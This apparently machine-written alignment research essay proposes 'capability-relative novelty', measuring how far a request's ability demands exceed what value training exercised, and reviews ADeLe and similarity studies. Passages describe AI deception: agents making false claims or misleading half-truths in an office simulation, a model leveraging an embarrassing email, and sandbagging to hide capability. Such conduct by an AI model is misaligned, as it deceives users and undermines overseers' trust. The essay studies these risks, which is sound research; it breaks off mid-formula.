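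The model's eighteen abilities form its ability profile. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task needs level 4 on the second scale and the model has only level 2. Zhou and colleagues also found that demand ratings predicted success on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the questions' text did.

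Among the 15 models profiled, larger models had more knowledge, while reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 were better at logical and quantitative reasoning, picking out relevant information, and mind modelling. The battery has only about 300 questions that test mind modelling, and the comparison was between different models, not between one model before and after training. But the results suggest that training a model to reason may improve abilities that affect how it deals with people, even if developers were mainly thinking of mathematics and code.

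### A working definition

Zhou and colleagues built their scales to measure performance. The definition below uses them to quantify capability-relative novelty, but it is a working proposal and not an established measure.

For each ability j, write dⱼ for the demand level of the input, aⱼ for the model's present ability level, and eⱼ for its exercised level. The exercised level, which is a new term, is the highest demand level of that ability that the model met successfully and often during value training. The novelty of an input x is then

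N(x) = max(0, d₁ − e₁, d₂ − e₂, … , dₖ − eₖ)

where k is the number of abilities. If no demand exceeds its exercised level, the novelty is zero. Otherwise it is the largest gap. Under the rule of thumb, a novelty of 2 means that only about a hundredth as many people could meet that demand as could meet the hardest one that the model regularly practised.

The definition uses the largest gap because an average could hide it. A two-level gap on one of sixteen abilities averages only 0.125 levels across all of them, just as one odd clause hardly changes the perplexity of a sixty-page lease.

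Only sixteen of ADeLe's eighteen scales belong in the formula. The formula should exclude atypicality because it is a judgement of how familiar a task is, and including it would bring similarity back into a measure meant as an alternative to similarity. The case for excluding volume is weaker. Length isn't an ability, but following instructions over a long task may be one, and a model whose value training consisted of short conversations has had little practice at it. The simplest solution is to report volume separately.

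Comparing the demands with both the exercised levels and the present abilities gives three ranges.

| Range | Condition | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Exercised | No demand exceeds its exercised level | The model can probably do the task, and value training covered demands at this level |
| Middle | At least one demand exceeds its exercised level, but none exceeds the model's present ability | The model can probably act competently, but value training did not cover demands this high |
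| Beyond ability | At least one demand exceeds the model's present ability | The model will probably just fail |

For an input in the middle range, good behaviour in value training is weaker evidence that the model will behave well. The model's values may still carry over well to that input, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

The boundary between the middle range and failure is gradual. In the supplement to the *Nature* article, which has the same title as the preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) give a simplified formula for the chance that a model meets a single demand:

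p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d)))

A model has a 73% chance of success when the demand is one level below its ability, and still has a 27% chance when the demand is one level above. A model that receives thousands of these harder requests will therefore succeed at some of them, and its values matter when it does.

The exercised level counts only successes because failed attempts may teach a model nothing about the choice a task involves. If a polite summary of the sixty-page lease misses the hidden clause and developers reward it anyway, the model learns something about politeness but not what to do when it finds such a clause.

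An ability might have a low exercised level, e, for two reasons, which depend on bⱼ, the model's ability level at the time of value training. If the level the input needs, d, is above b, the ability was absent at that level, and the model would mostly have failed on harder training examples. If d is above e but not above b, the ability was present but the model hardly used it. The novelty is the same in both cases, but developers can deal with an unused ability by adding harder examples to the existing value training, while for an absent ability they need to do more value training after the model has acquired it.

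### Two letters to a landlord

Suppose a model's value training included this request: "Write a short reply to my landlord asking him to fix the heating." After release, the model receives two new requests, one that replaces "heating" with "shower" and another that replaces "asking" with "pressuring".

The training example has 12 distinct words. Each new request shares 11 of them and adds one, so its word overlap with the example is 11/13, or about 0.85. An embedding model might separate them slightly, but all three texts are about a tenant's letter on repairs.

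The letters require different abilities. Asking a landlord to fix a shower takes ordinary politeness. Pressuring him effectively requires the model to work out what he cares about, predict how he will react, and know what the law requires of him. The table gives invented levels for three abilities.

| | Mind modelling | Logical reasoning | Applied knowledge, including law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercised level (e) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
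| Ability during value training (b) | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Present ability (a) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Demand of the shower letter (d) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Demand of the pressure letter (d) | 3 | 2 | 3 |

For the shower letter, none of the demands exceeds the exercised level:

N = max(0, 1 − 1, 1 − 2, 1 − 2) = 0

For the pressure letter, two of them do:

N = max(0, 3 − 1, 2 − 2, 3 − 2) = 2

Every demand of the pressure letter is within the model's present ability, so the request is in the middle range. The gap in law exists because the model seldom had to use its legal knowledge during value training, although it knew enough (3.6, against a demand of 3). The gap in mind modelling exists because the model's ability was only 2.1 at the time, so it could not reliably have written a letter like this.

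The new ability lets the model choose between reminding the landlord of his legal duties with a reasonable deadline and inventing a lawsuit to frighten him. A model that learned to be honest in simple letters may well be honest here too, but if its training letters never required it to predict what would frighten someone, they are weak evidence of whether it will be.

Suppose an older copy of the same model had the same value training but none of the later capability training. Its novelty score for the pressure letter is also 2, because the exercised levels are the same. But its mind modelling is still at 2.1, so the letter is beyond its ability. The simplified formula gives it a 29% chance of meeting that demand, compared with 69% for the newer copy. A developer therefore needs the ability levels as well as the novelty score to know whether to worry about the model's values or just expect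 a poor letter.

### How to measure it

The exercised levels come from the value-training data. A developer would first rate those examples with the sixteen rubrics and discard the ones the model failed. For each ability, the developer would then plot what share of the remaining examples reach each demand level. Suppose that 10,000 examples remain, with these demands for mind modelling:

| Demand level | Examples at this level | Share at this level or above |
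|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,100 | 100% |
| 1 | 3,750 | 39% |
| 2 | 130 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 19 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.01% |

The one example at level 4 shouldn't count as coverage. A model can get a single hard example right by luck, or learn something from it that applies only to that case. The developer therefore needs to require a minimum share of examples at that level, but no one has established what that share should be. In the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues, changing 2% of the fine-tuning examples was enough to reverse the model's usual choice. That suggests 2% as a starting point, though those examples involved a conflict between a rule and a profit and did not test harder abilities.

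Lowering the minimum share from 2% to 1% raises the exercised level for mind modelling from 1 to 2, which lowers the novelty of the pressure letter from 2 to 1. Anyone who reports a novelty score should therefore state the minimum share used, and preferably show how the score changes with other minimums.

The examples should be varied as well as numerous. Two hundred versions of one chess problem might raise the exercised level for logical reasoning to 4, but they would be very little evidence of how the model behaves when it uses the same ability to find gaps in a tax law.

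Developers can rate a random sample instead of the whole dataset. A sample of 5,000 examples would be enough to estimate a 2% share to within about 0.4 percentage points. At sixteen ratings per example, that takes 80,000 calls to the annotating model. A sample this size might miss very rare hard examples, but those wouldn't count as coverage anyway.

The next step is to measure the model's abilities, first on the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the time of value training and then on the version that people will use. Zhou and colleagues recommend their smaller battery, ADeLe-Light, particularly for comparing a model at different stages of development, as this step does. They made it by removing most of the questions whose demands closely matched those of others. The remaining 6,179 questions give nearly the same profiles as the full set. A developer that alternates between capability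 training and value training would need a checkpoint for each round.

Finally, the developer rates new inputs and flags the ones in the middle range. Rating every request as it arrives would be slow and expensive, since each one needs sixteen ratings. It would be more practical to rate a sample of real requests and write tests of the model's values that make similar demands. Outsiders can measure a model's present abilities, but they can't calculate its exercised levels without its training data.

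An agent's task may also become more demanding as the agent works on it. "Fix the failing test" looks routine, but the model may discover that the test fails because a colleague has hidden a mistake. Developers would have to rate such a task again at later steps, taking into account what the model has found by then. ADeLe's battery contains few tasks of this kind.

### How reliable are the ratings?

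To check GPT-4o's ratings, Zhou and colleagues sampled 50 questions for each of the eighteen scales. Five of the researchers rated them, three to a question, and then met to settle their larger disagreements. They measured agreement with an index that equals 1 when raters give identical scores and 0 when their scores vary as much as random ones would. Researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. The human raters averaged 0.83 before meeting, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 against their consensus. Its lowest agreement was 0.75, for knowledge of applied sciences.

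One passage of the preprint describes the comparison with GPT-4o as a rank correlation, but this is probably a slip, because the methods section uses the agreement index. A rank correlation would be weaker evidence, since a rater who scored everything one level too high would still have a perfect one. A more serious limitation is that all the human raters co-authored the study. Strangers with only the rubrics might agree less. Agreement also shows that people and GPT-4o read the rubrics in a similar way, but it doesn't show that a rating is correct. The researchers say that there is no ground truth for the levels.

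Small errors can matter when a score depends on the largest gap. Suppose an input demands exactly the exercised level of five abilities and less of the rest, and the annotator has a 5% chance of rating each of those five demands one level too high. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false gap is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Rating each input several times would help with random errors. Ignoring gaps of a single level would help more, but would also miss some real gaps.

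An annotator's limits are harder to correct. A model that misses a clause near the end of a long lease will probably rate the lease as easy to check. It will tend to underrate the demands of tasks that are beyond its ability, which are the tasks most likely to fall in the middle range for a stronger model. Developers should use an annotator at least as capable as the model under study, or give the annotator notes on what the task involves.

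Safety filters may be another obstacle. Zhou and colleagues dropped 0.9% of their questions, for which GPT-4o gave no usable rating, sometimes because OpenAI's filters had flagged the question. That loss is minor for exam-style questions, but value-training data deliberately includes many harmful requests, and a commercial model might refuse to rate a large share of them.

### The top of the scale

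ADeLe's battery has very few good questions at level 5 and above, and its rubrics do not distinguish levels above 5. The ability levels above 5 in the published profiles therefore come from extrapolating the fitted curves, which assume that every model's success rate falls to zero by level 20. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, answered 84% of all the battery's questions correctly, and newer models are stronger.

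For a very capable model, much of the middle range may lie above level 5. If value training included many tasks rated 5+, every harder task would also be rated 5+ and have a novelty of zero, no matter how much harder it was. Zhou and colleagues propose rating all 5+ tasks again with an additional rubric that runs from 5 to 10+. Until someone builds that rubric, any novelty score that involves a 5+ rating should count as a minimum.

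### Tasks with more than one route

A demand rating describes what a task needs, but there may be several ways to do the task. In test theory, abilities are compensatory if one can make up for another. Zhou and colleagues give the example of recognising a person by face or by voice. A language model might similarly work out a chemistry answer by logic without remembering the relevant fact. An annotator who assumes the model needs the fact would give the question a high knowledge rating, and might report a knowledge gap that doesn't affect this model.

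The researchers' simplified formula gives some idea of how much abilities can compensate for one another. It calculates the chance p of meeting each of the eighteen demands, adds a nineteenth value for the chance of guessing the answer, and combines them:

S = ( (1/19) · Σ pᵢʳ )^(1/r)

With r = 1, this is an ordinary average, so strength on one scale can fully make up for weakness on another. As r becomes very negative, the result approaches the smallest of the nineteen values. The researchers tried an average, a geometric mean (r = 0) and r = 0.25, and found that r = 0.25 best separated successes from failures. This suggests that a shortfall on one ability matters more than a plain average would imply, but that other abilities can partly make up for it. The working definition takes the largest gap, which allows no compensation, so it will sometimes raise a false alarm.

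A route that needs less ability can also be worse behaviour. In the case of the tenant's letter, a crude threat takes much less mind modelling than an honest and persuasive letter. An older model that can't write a good letter might therefore still write a threatening one. It would be most accurate to rate the route the model took, using a record of its work. That is possible in an experiment or a later review, but not for a monitor that has to decide before the model replies.

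The opposite error occurs when a task combines abilities that the model has only practised separately. Suppose value training covered level 3 in mind modelling through advice about friendships and level 3 in law through textbook questions. A request that needs both would have zero novelty, even though the model has never combined them. Covering every combination isn't realistic, since nineteen scales with six levels each allow about 600 trillion. A developer could at least check the pairs of abilities that matter most for safety.

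### Abilities that tests fail to bring out

A model may be able to do more than its test results suggest. Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, two older OpenAI models in the study, often repeated the question instead of answering it. They had not been trained to follow instructions, so their low scores probably reflect that as well as a lack of ability. Zhou and colleagues also ran o1 at low reasoning effort. It might have scored higher with more time to reason or with tools.

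If a test underestimates the model's present ability, some inputs in the middle range will seem too hard for the model. A developer would then expect harmless failure from a model that can do the task. If a test underestimates the ability the model had during value training, the model will seem to have lacked an ability that it had but didn't use. This is a particular risk for checkpoints that have not yet learned to follow instructions. Developers can reduce both errors by trying several prompts, allowing more reasoning and tools, and using the best result as the estimate.

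Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to deal with. Zhou and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could use the public rubrics to choose which questions a model should get wrong, to make a highly capable model's profile look convincingly like a weaker model's.

### Rubrics made for performance

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring the propensities of AI systems, explains ADeLe's demand ratings as the requirements "a fully competent solver must satisfy to produce a correct answer". Zhou and colleagues chose only questions with an objective answer, and left out tasks with several valid answers or long written replies, which make up much of value training. The rubrics may still work for these tasks, but the checks on GPT-4o's ratings don't show that they do.

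The abilities a task needs can also differ from the abilities that give a model new options. Sorting a company's emails into folders takes little skill. But while sorting, a model with strong mind modelling might notice that one email would be very embarrassing for a manager, and realise it could use this against her. The rating for the sorting task would not include mind modelling at that level. To apply the definition to values, annotators would have to rate the important choices a situation allows as well as the assigned task. Carlsmith's classification of inputs by the options they open to an AI system would be a natural starting point.

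Some situations test a model's values in new ways even though they demand little ability. Advising someone whether to tell a dying relative a painful truth may take no more knowledge or reasoning than an ordinary conversation, so the task's novelty score could be zero. A difficult integral could have a high score without raising any question of values. A flag for the middle range is therefore only a reason to test the model's behaviour on similar inputs, and developers would also need other ways to find unfamiliar moral situations.

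Zhou and colleagues encourage others to add rubrics for propensities and values. They point out that, unlike ability scales, these scales might not run from worse to better. A model can be too cautious or too reckless, so a higher level of caution doesn't mean that it can meet more demands.

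## Does similarity or demand better predict what a model can do?

People often explain a language model's success on a task by saying that the training data contained similar text. If they are right, an input-similarity metric should predict which tasks a model will do well on. A rival approach predicts this from ratings of the abilities each task demands. Yauney and colleagues tested the similarity explanation in 2023, and Zhou and colleagues tested demand ratings in 2025. Both teams counted correct answers, so their results are evidence about success at tasks, not about values.

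### One task in several languages

Similarity predicts accuracy best when the task stays the same and only the text changes. In the forum test, for example, Pythia-6.9B lost accuracy as the researchers translated more of each post, although the right answer and the reasoning behind it stayed the same.

Yauney and colleagues found the same trend on XNLI, a harder task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They translated the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each English example into other languages, and accuracy tended to fall as the translated share rose. They used Google Translate, so translation errors may account for some of the drop in accuracy.

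Demand ratings would probably miss the effect of changing a question's language. None of ADeLe's eighteen scales measures how well a model knows a particular language, so a question and its Swahili translation should receive similar ratings. For a model trained mostly on English, a simple comparison of word frequencies would give a better warning that the translation may be harder.

Similarity also matters for recalling facts. Yauney and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models answered arithmetic and factual questions correctly more often when the numbers or names in them were common in the pretraining data. This makes sense because a model is more likely to recall a fact that appeared often in its training data.

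### Different tasks

The researchers compared tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a small, varied subset of a much larger collection of tests. They rescaled each score so that guessing earned 0 and perfect accuracy earned 100, and calculated the rank correlation between each similarity metric and the scores. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put the tasks in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

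The study used three models. Pythia was trained on the Pile and T5 on C4. Flan-T5 is a version of T5 trained further on more than 1,800 tasks to make it better at following instructions. The table gives the correlations for prompts without worked examples. The second column gives the sign each correlation should have if similarity makes tasks easier.

| Metric | Expected sign | Pythia-6.9B | T5 | Flan-T5 |
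|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram KL divergence | − | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.67 |
| MAUVE | + | −0.36 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Highest cosine | + | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Mean cosine of the 1,000 nearest documents | + | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| Input perplexity | − | 0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Answer perplexity | − | 0.44 | 0.09 | −0.21 |

Most of the correlations are close to zero, and several have the wrong sign. Pythia tended to do better on tasks where its perplexity on the correct answer was higher.

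None of the correlations is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Six metrics and five combinations of model and prompt made thirty tests, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, one or two would probably look significant by chance. The researchers therefore divided the threshold by thirty, which gives 0.0017. Flan-T5's correlation of −0.67 has a p-value of 0.005, which would be significant in a single test but is above the corrected threshold.

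That threshold is very demanding for a study of about sixteen tasks, because a correlation would have to be stronger than roughly 0.7 to pass it. Pythia's correlation of 0.08 for the highest cosine is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.55. The experiment is good evidence that similarity does not explain most of the variation in Pythia's scores, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. The metrics also did not correlate significantly with one another, so some must be poor measures of whatever similarity might matter.

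The best evidence that similarity may matter comes from Flan-T5. Flan-T5 and T5 were both compared with C4, so their KL divergence scores are the same, but the correlation with accuracy is −0.67 for Flan-T5 and only −0.10 for T5. The difference must come from what the models can do. Yauney and colleagues point out that a model that fails almost every task can't show any benefit from similarity, and Flan-T5 was the best of the three models. Perhaps similarity starts to matter once a model is competent enough to attempt the tasks. Flan-T5's correlation was almost as strong (−0.64) when the prompt included two worked examples, but this is weak confirmation because the tasks were the same.

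The largest model had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Yauney and colleagues suggest that similarity might matter more above some size. It could also matter less, since a model that solves nearly every task leaves little variation in accuracy to explain. They also suggest that all the benchmark tasks may have been so close to the Pile and C4 that the remaining differences were too small to affect accuracy. They conclude that similarity is unlikely to be the most important factor in this setting, but say they have not disproved the similarity explanation.

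### Different questions within a task

Comparing whole tasks can mislead, because a hard task may happen to use familiar language. The researchers therefore also compared examples within each task, where difficulty should vary less. They took up to 100 examples from each BIG-bench Lite task and searched the full Pile for the document closest to each example. The examples Pythia got right were not significantly closer to the Pile than the ones it got wrong.

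They ran a similar test on GLUE, an older set of language-understanding tasks, with a 3-billion-parameter T5 model fine-tuned on GLUE's training examples. This time they compared 250 new examples per task with both C4 and the fine-tuning data. Neither kind of similarity correlated with accuracy. The result for the fine-tuning data is particularly interesting because those examples came from the same tasks the model was tested on. But examples of one task tend to resemble each other, so the range of similarity may have been too narrow to reveal an effect.

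Given the same forum posts, Pythia could tell which forum a post came from, but not whether it was posted before or after noon. A method that used only the posts' word counts or embeddings would have to predict the same accuracy on both tasks.

The noon question was nearly impossible, but Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested more reasonable tasks. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, they asked language models to predict characteristics of individuals from tables of data, without any examples to learn from. Performance varied greatly, even between tasks that used the same dataset. On tasks where a model did well overall, its predicted probabilities were also a better guide to which individual answers were right. A user therefore needs some evidence about the task itself before relying on a model's confidence, and familiar-looking data doesn't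 provide it.

### Predicting one answer at a time

Zhou and colleagues tested whether demand ratings could predict if a model would answer a question correctly. They used the ADeLe battery, which covers 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks, and the 15 models they had profiled. For each model, they trained three predictors on a record of which questions it had answered correctly, then used each predictor to estimate the model's chance of success on held-out questions.

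The demand-based predictor used each question's eighteen demand levels and the rating of how hard its answer is to guess. It was a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of simple tests, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3.

The embedding-based predictor was also a random forest, but its input was the average of the GloVe vectors for the words in the question. GloVe is an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector.

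The text-based predictor was Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to read a question and predict whether the other model would answer it correctly.

The researchers tested all three predictors by holding back a random tenth of the questions at a time (the in-distribution test), then whole tasks, then whole benchmarks. A held-back benchmark was new to the predictor, but the language model under study may have seen it many times in pretraining. The tests therefore measure how well a way of describing questions carries over to other questions, not how well a model copes with inputs unlike its own training data.

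The main measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got right had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Suppose the predictor gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three questions the model got right, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two it got wrong. Of the six possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has the higher probability in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A predictor that guesses at random scores about 0.5, and so does one that gives every question the model's average accuracy.

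| Predictor | Same mix of questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Average GloVe embedding | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

These figures, from the preprint, are averages over the 15 models weighted by each model's accuracy, so OpenAI's o1 counts about eight times as much as Babbage-002. Zhou and colleagues later reported nearly the same results for the demand-based predictor (0.838, 0.811 and 0.747) in the supplement to the *Nature* article.

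The demand-based predictor was also better calibrated: its probabilities were closer to the actual success rates. If a predictor gives each question in a group a 70% chance of success and the model solves 60% of them, the predictor's calibration error for that group is 10 percentage points. On new benchmarks, the average error was about 4 points for the demand-based predictor, 11 for the embedding-based one and 12 for the fine-tuned model. Calibration matters for setting thresholds, such as passing a request to a person whenever the predicted chance of success is below 80%.

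On new benchmarks, the demand-based predictor had a higher AUROC than the fine-tuned model for all 15 models. But in the in-distribution test, the fine-tuned model had a slightly higher AUROC for ten of the 15.

### Why the embeddings did so badly

The embedding-based predictor's score of 0.48 on new benchmarks is weak evidence about modern embeddings, because the predictor averages GloVe word vectors. Averaging discards word order, so "the tenant owes the landlord" and "the landlord owes the tenant" get the same representation. Current embedding models represent words in context and would distinguish more questions than GloVe can, though they may still miss small changes in what a problem requires.

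Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that the other predictors relied more on superficial features. For example, a chemistry benchmark has its own vocabulary, so a predictor can learn which words appear in questions the model usually gets wrong without learning why it gets them wrong. This works well for predicting results on other questions from the same benchmark, but helps little with a benchmark about tax law.

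For some models, the embedding-based predictor did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.40 for GPT-4o on new benchmarks. This may be partly because of how the researchers held out data. When they remove an easy benchmark, the remaining questions are harder on average, so a predictor with no useful information will assign low success rates to the easy questions they removed. If they then pooled predictions from all the benchmarks, the AUROC would fall below 0.5. The low score would then reflect a lack of useful information and would not show that embeddings are systematically misleading.

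This comparison has a more basic limit as a test of similarity, because neither the embedding-based predictor nor the fine-tuned model measures how close a question is to a language model's training data. Both learn from the language model's past successes and failures, which an input-similarity metric doesn't use.

The closest thing to a similarity score in the experiment is ADeLe's atypicality rating, GPT-4o's judgement of how unlikely a question is to have appeared before. To see how much each rating mattered, Zhou and colleagues shuffled its values and measured how much worse the predictions became. Atypicality ranked tenth out of nineteen. The most important ratings were for recognising the limits of one's knowledge and for how hard the answer is to guess. This suggests that familiarity helps predict performance but is far from the best predictor. However, a language model's guess about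 what is on the internet is a rough substitute for a search of the training corpus.

### Demands or a better reader?

The demand-based predictor and the fine-tuned model tied in the in-distribution test, which shows that a question's text contains much information about its demands. This must be so, because GPT-4o rated the demands from the text alone. The two predictors differ in what they extract from the text and in how well that transfers to other questions.

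They also differ in which model reads the questions. GPT-4o is a much stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B, so it may have understood the questions better. The supplement allows a fairer comparison, because Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with two other models, including the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tried predictors that used fewer ratings, and one that used only GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty from 1 to 5.

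| Information given to the predictor | Same mix of questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nineteen ratings, by GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| All nineteen ratings, by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| All nineteen ratings, by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Sixteen ability and knowledge ratings, by GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Atypicality, volume and guessability, by GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
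| One difficulty rating, by GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The question's text, read by fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

When both methods use an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the reader, the fine-tuned model does better in the in-distribution test and on new tasks. The demand ratings do better only on new benchmarks, by about 0.02 instead of 0.06. A difference that small could easily depend on which twenty benchmarks the battery includes. Much of the advantage in the main results therefore probably comes from GPT-4o's skill as a reader, and a stronger fine-tuned model might match the demand ratings.

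The single difficulty rating is a surprisingly good predictor. On new benchmarks it matched the fine-tuned model, which took about 300 GPU-hours to train for each model studied. (The supplement's captions seem to swap this rating's results for new tasks and new benchmarks, but the two figures are almost identical.) Using the full set of ability ratings improved the prediction moderately, adding 0.05 on new benchmarks and 0.11 in the in-distribution test. For novelty, the separate abilities matter more than these averages suggest, because a single difficulty rating can't show which ability a model's training didn't exercise.

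The sixteen ability and knowledge ratings did nearly as well as all nineteen. The working definition of capability-relative novelty uses the same sixteen, so it loses little as a description of what makes questions hard by leaving out atypicality and volume. But atypicality, volume and guessability also did quite well on their own. Apparently, many benchmark questions are hard because they are long or because the answer is difficult to guess, and a predictor can use this without any information about reasoning or knowledge.

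Two results suggest that GPT-4o's demand ratings don't just reflect which questions it would get wrong itself. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models whether it or DeepSeek-V3 produced the ratings, with an AUROC of 0.88 in both cases. The differences between GPT-4o's ratings and those of the human raters also had almost no average correlation with its failures.

### Weaker predictions for reasoning models

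Demand ratings have a smaller advantage for reasoning models, which most resemble current models. On new benchmarks, the demand-based predictor's AUROC exceeded the fine-tuned model's by an average of 0.08 for the nine models that answer directly and 0.02 for the six reasoning models. For o1, the two AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.710 and 0.704.

The demand-based predictor also did worse on reasoning models. For o1, its AUROC fell from 0.85 on the in-distribution test to 0.71 on the new benchmarks, compared with a fall from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the battery having too few very hard questions, which leaves little information about the limits of the best models' abilities. Similarly, it has too few very easy questions for the weakest models.

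Their other explanation for the fall is that the benchmarks cover different parts of the range of demands. If only one benchmark combines advanced chemistry with long calculations, a predictor trained without it has little basis for predicting performance on it. The researchers expect that a more varied battery would raise results on new benchmarks to the level of the in-distribution test. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

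### Difficulty measured from results

Researchers can also measure difficulty from models' results instead of using rubrics. In item response theory, a method from educational testing, they use a table of who answered which question correctly to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. A question that only the best models can answer gets a high difficulty, whatever its wording. This would easily separate the simple and hard edits in MATH-Perturb, because models' scores on them differ so much.

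But the method needs results for each question, so on its own it can't rate a request that no model has answered yet. Its estimates can also change when researchers add new models to the table. They would be most useful for checking demand ratings on questions that models have already answered, or for training a model to predict difficulty from the text. The supplement describes a related earlier experiment in which a small language model learned to predict a larger model's results and could have screened out nearly half of the larger model's failures.

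Neither similarity nor demand can guarantee that a model will answer every question of a given kind correctly. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that, for rule-like abilities such as arithmetic, a finite set of tests can't in general rule out errors on untested cases.

### From demands to the middle range

The ADeLe experiment mainly supports one half of the condition for the middle range, that an input demands no more than the model can do now. The relevant test used the simplified formula, which combines abilities and demands without a trained predictor. Zhou and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.76 for its best version. But they estimated the ability levels from the same battery of questions, so this figure probably overstates how well the formula would do on new questions.

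The trained predictor is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants to predict whether a model can handle a request, at least where there are enough past results to train it. The ability profile still helps explain a prediction, since it shows which demand the model is likely not to meet.

The experiment does not test the exercised level. Zhou and colleagues had no data on what the 15 models practised during value training, and they didn't need any to predict whether a model would answer correctly, because that depends on what the model can do now, not on when it learned to do it. Only experiments on behaviour can show whether the exercised level helps predict a model's choices.

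## How can a familiar request be new to a model's values?

The exercised level can help predict a model's choices only if the model's values depend on which abilities it used during value training. A hypothetical example shows how they could.

A man selling a used van asks a model: "The buyer wants to know whether I've had any other offers. Please draft a reply." According to his notes, a dealer offered $9,000 in March and withdrew the offer a week later, and nobody has made one since. The model could reply in at least three ways.

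| Reply | Contains a false sentence? | Likely to create a false belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer: "No, I don't have any other offers at the moment." | No | No |
| Lie: "Yes, I have another offer of $9,000." | Yes | Yes |
| Half-truth: "A dealer offered me $9,000 in March, so I'm hoping for something close to that." | No | Yes, that the dealer is still interested |

Suppose a model is bad at predicting what readers will infer during value training. It can give the plain answer or lie, but it can't deliberately mislead readers with true sentences. The developers penalise lies, and the model learns to give the plain answer.

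The model may behave that way because it learned to avoid false sentences or because it learned to avoid creating false beliefs. Both tendencies lead to the same replies as long as lying is the only way the model can mislead anyone.

Months later, after more capability training, the model can predict what the buyer will infer from each sentence, so it can now write the half-truth deliberately. The seller sends the same request, word for word, so its distance from the training example is zero. The model will still give the plain answer if it learned to avoid creating false beliefs. But if it learned only to avoid false sentences, its values, which may not have changed, don't rule out the half-truth, and the seller's wish for a good price is a reason to use it.

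A demand rating could also miss the change, because the plain answer takes very little modelling of other minds. The request falls in the middle range only if annotators also rate the demands of telling the half-truth.

Current models do mislead with true sentences. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated an office in which AI agents divide up tasks for four employees. Two employees had said in private messages that they wanted to avoid a colleague because of repeated harassment, and another agent kept asking for the reasons behind each preference. Nobody told the agents to deceive. The main analysis covers seven open-weight models. Of the 135 agents that tried to avoid the colleague, 41 made false claims, and another 66 made none but presented some true consideration as if it were their real reason.

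These agents also had instructions not to reveal private information, a motive for concealment that the van example lacks. They could still have declined to explain or accepted the other task. The experiment covers one scenario and doesn't show how the models acquired the tendency, so it supports the example's last step but not its account of training.

### What training behaviour leaves open

A model's behaviour in training does not determine its values when that behaviour fits more than one set of values. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for two goals that look the same in training but lead to different behaviour out of distribution. It shows that training in an ambiguous environment can leave an agent with the wrong goal.

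Usually a new kind of input separates the two goals. In the van example the input stays the same and the set of possible replies grows. Write Y₀(x) for the replies to request x that the model could deliberately produce during value training, and Y₁(x) for those it can produce now. Let V(x, y) be 1 if a tendency permits reply y and 0 if it doesn't. Then

V_sentences(x, y) = V_beliefs(x, y) for every y in Y₀(x)

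but the two differ for the half-truth, which is in Y₁(x) and not in Y₀(x). Ten thousand more training requests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the equation would hold for all of them.

Pretraining also influences the result. Pretraining data contains many complaints about half-truths, so the model may well connect a penalty for lying with a broader idea of honesty. The narrow tendency therefore isn't guaranteed, but the ambiguity means that developers can't tell which tendency they have produced just by watching the model's behaviour in training.

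Graders can also define deception too narrowly. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark of negotiations between language models, evaluates models with an automated judge that counts a statement as a lie only if the speaker presents it as a concrete fact and it invents something or misstates the speaker's own position or the rules. The half-truth about the dealer is not a lie by that definition, so a developer who trained a model with a similar judge would not penalise it, even if the model wrote it by accident. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, also counts misleading omission as deception, which it defines as a selectively incomplete response that creates a material false impression. A grader with that definition could distinguish the two tendencies, provided the model produced some half-truths to grade.

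### How abilities outrun value training

The simplest route is that the model lacked the ability. Reinforcement learning grades only the replies a model produces. For one request, the training update follows

∇J = Σ p(y | x) · R(x, y) · ∇ log p(y | x)

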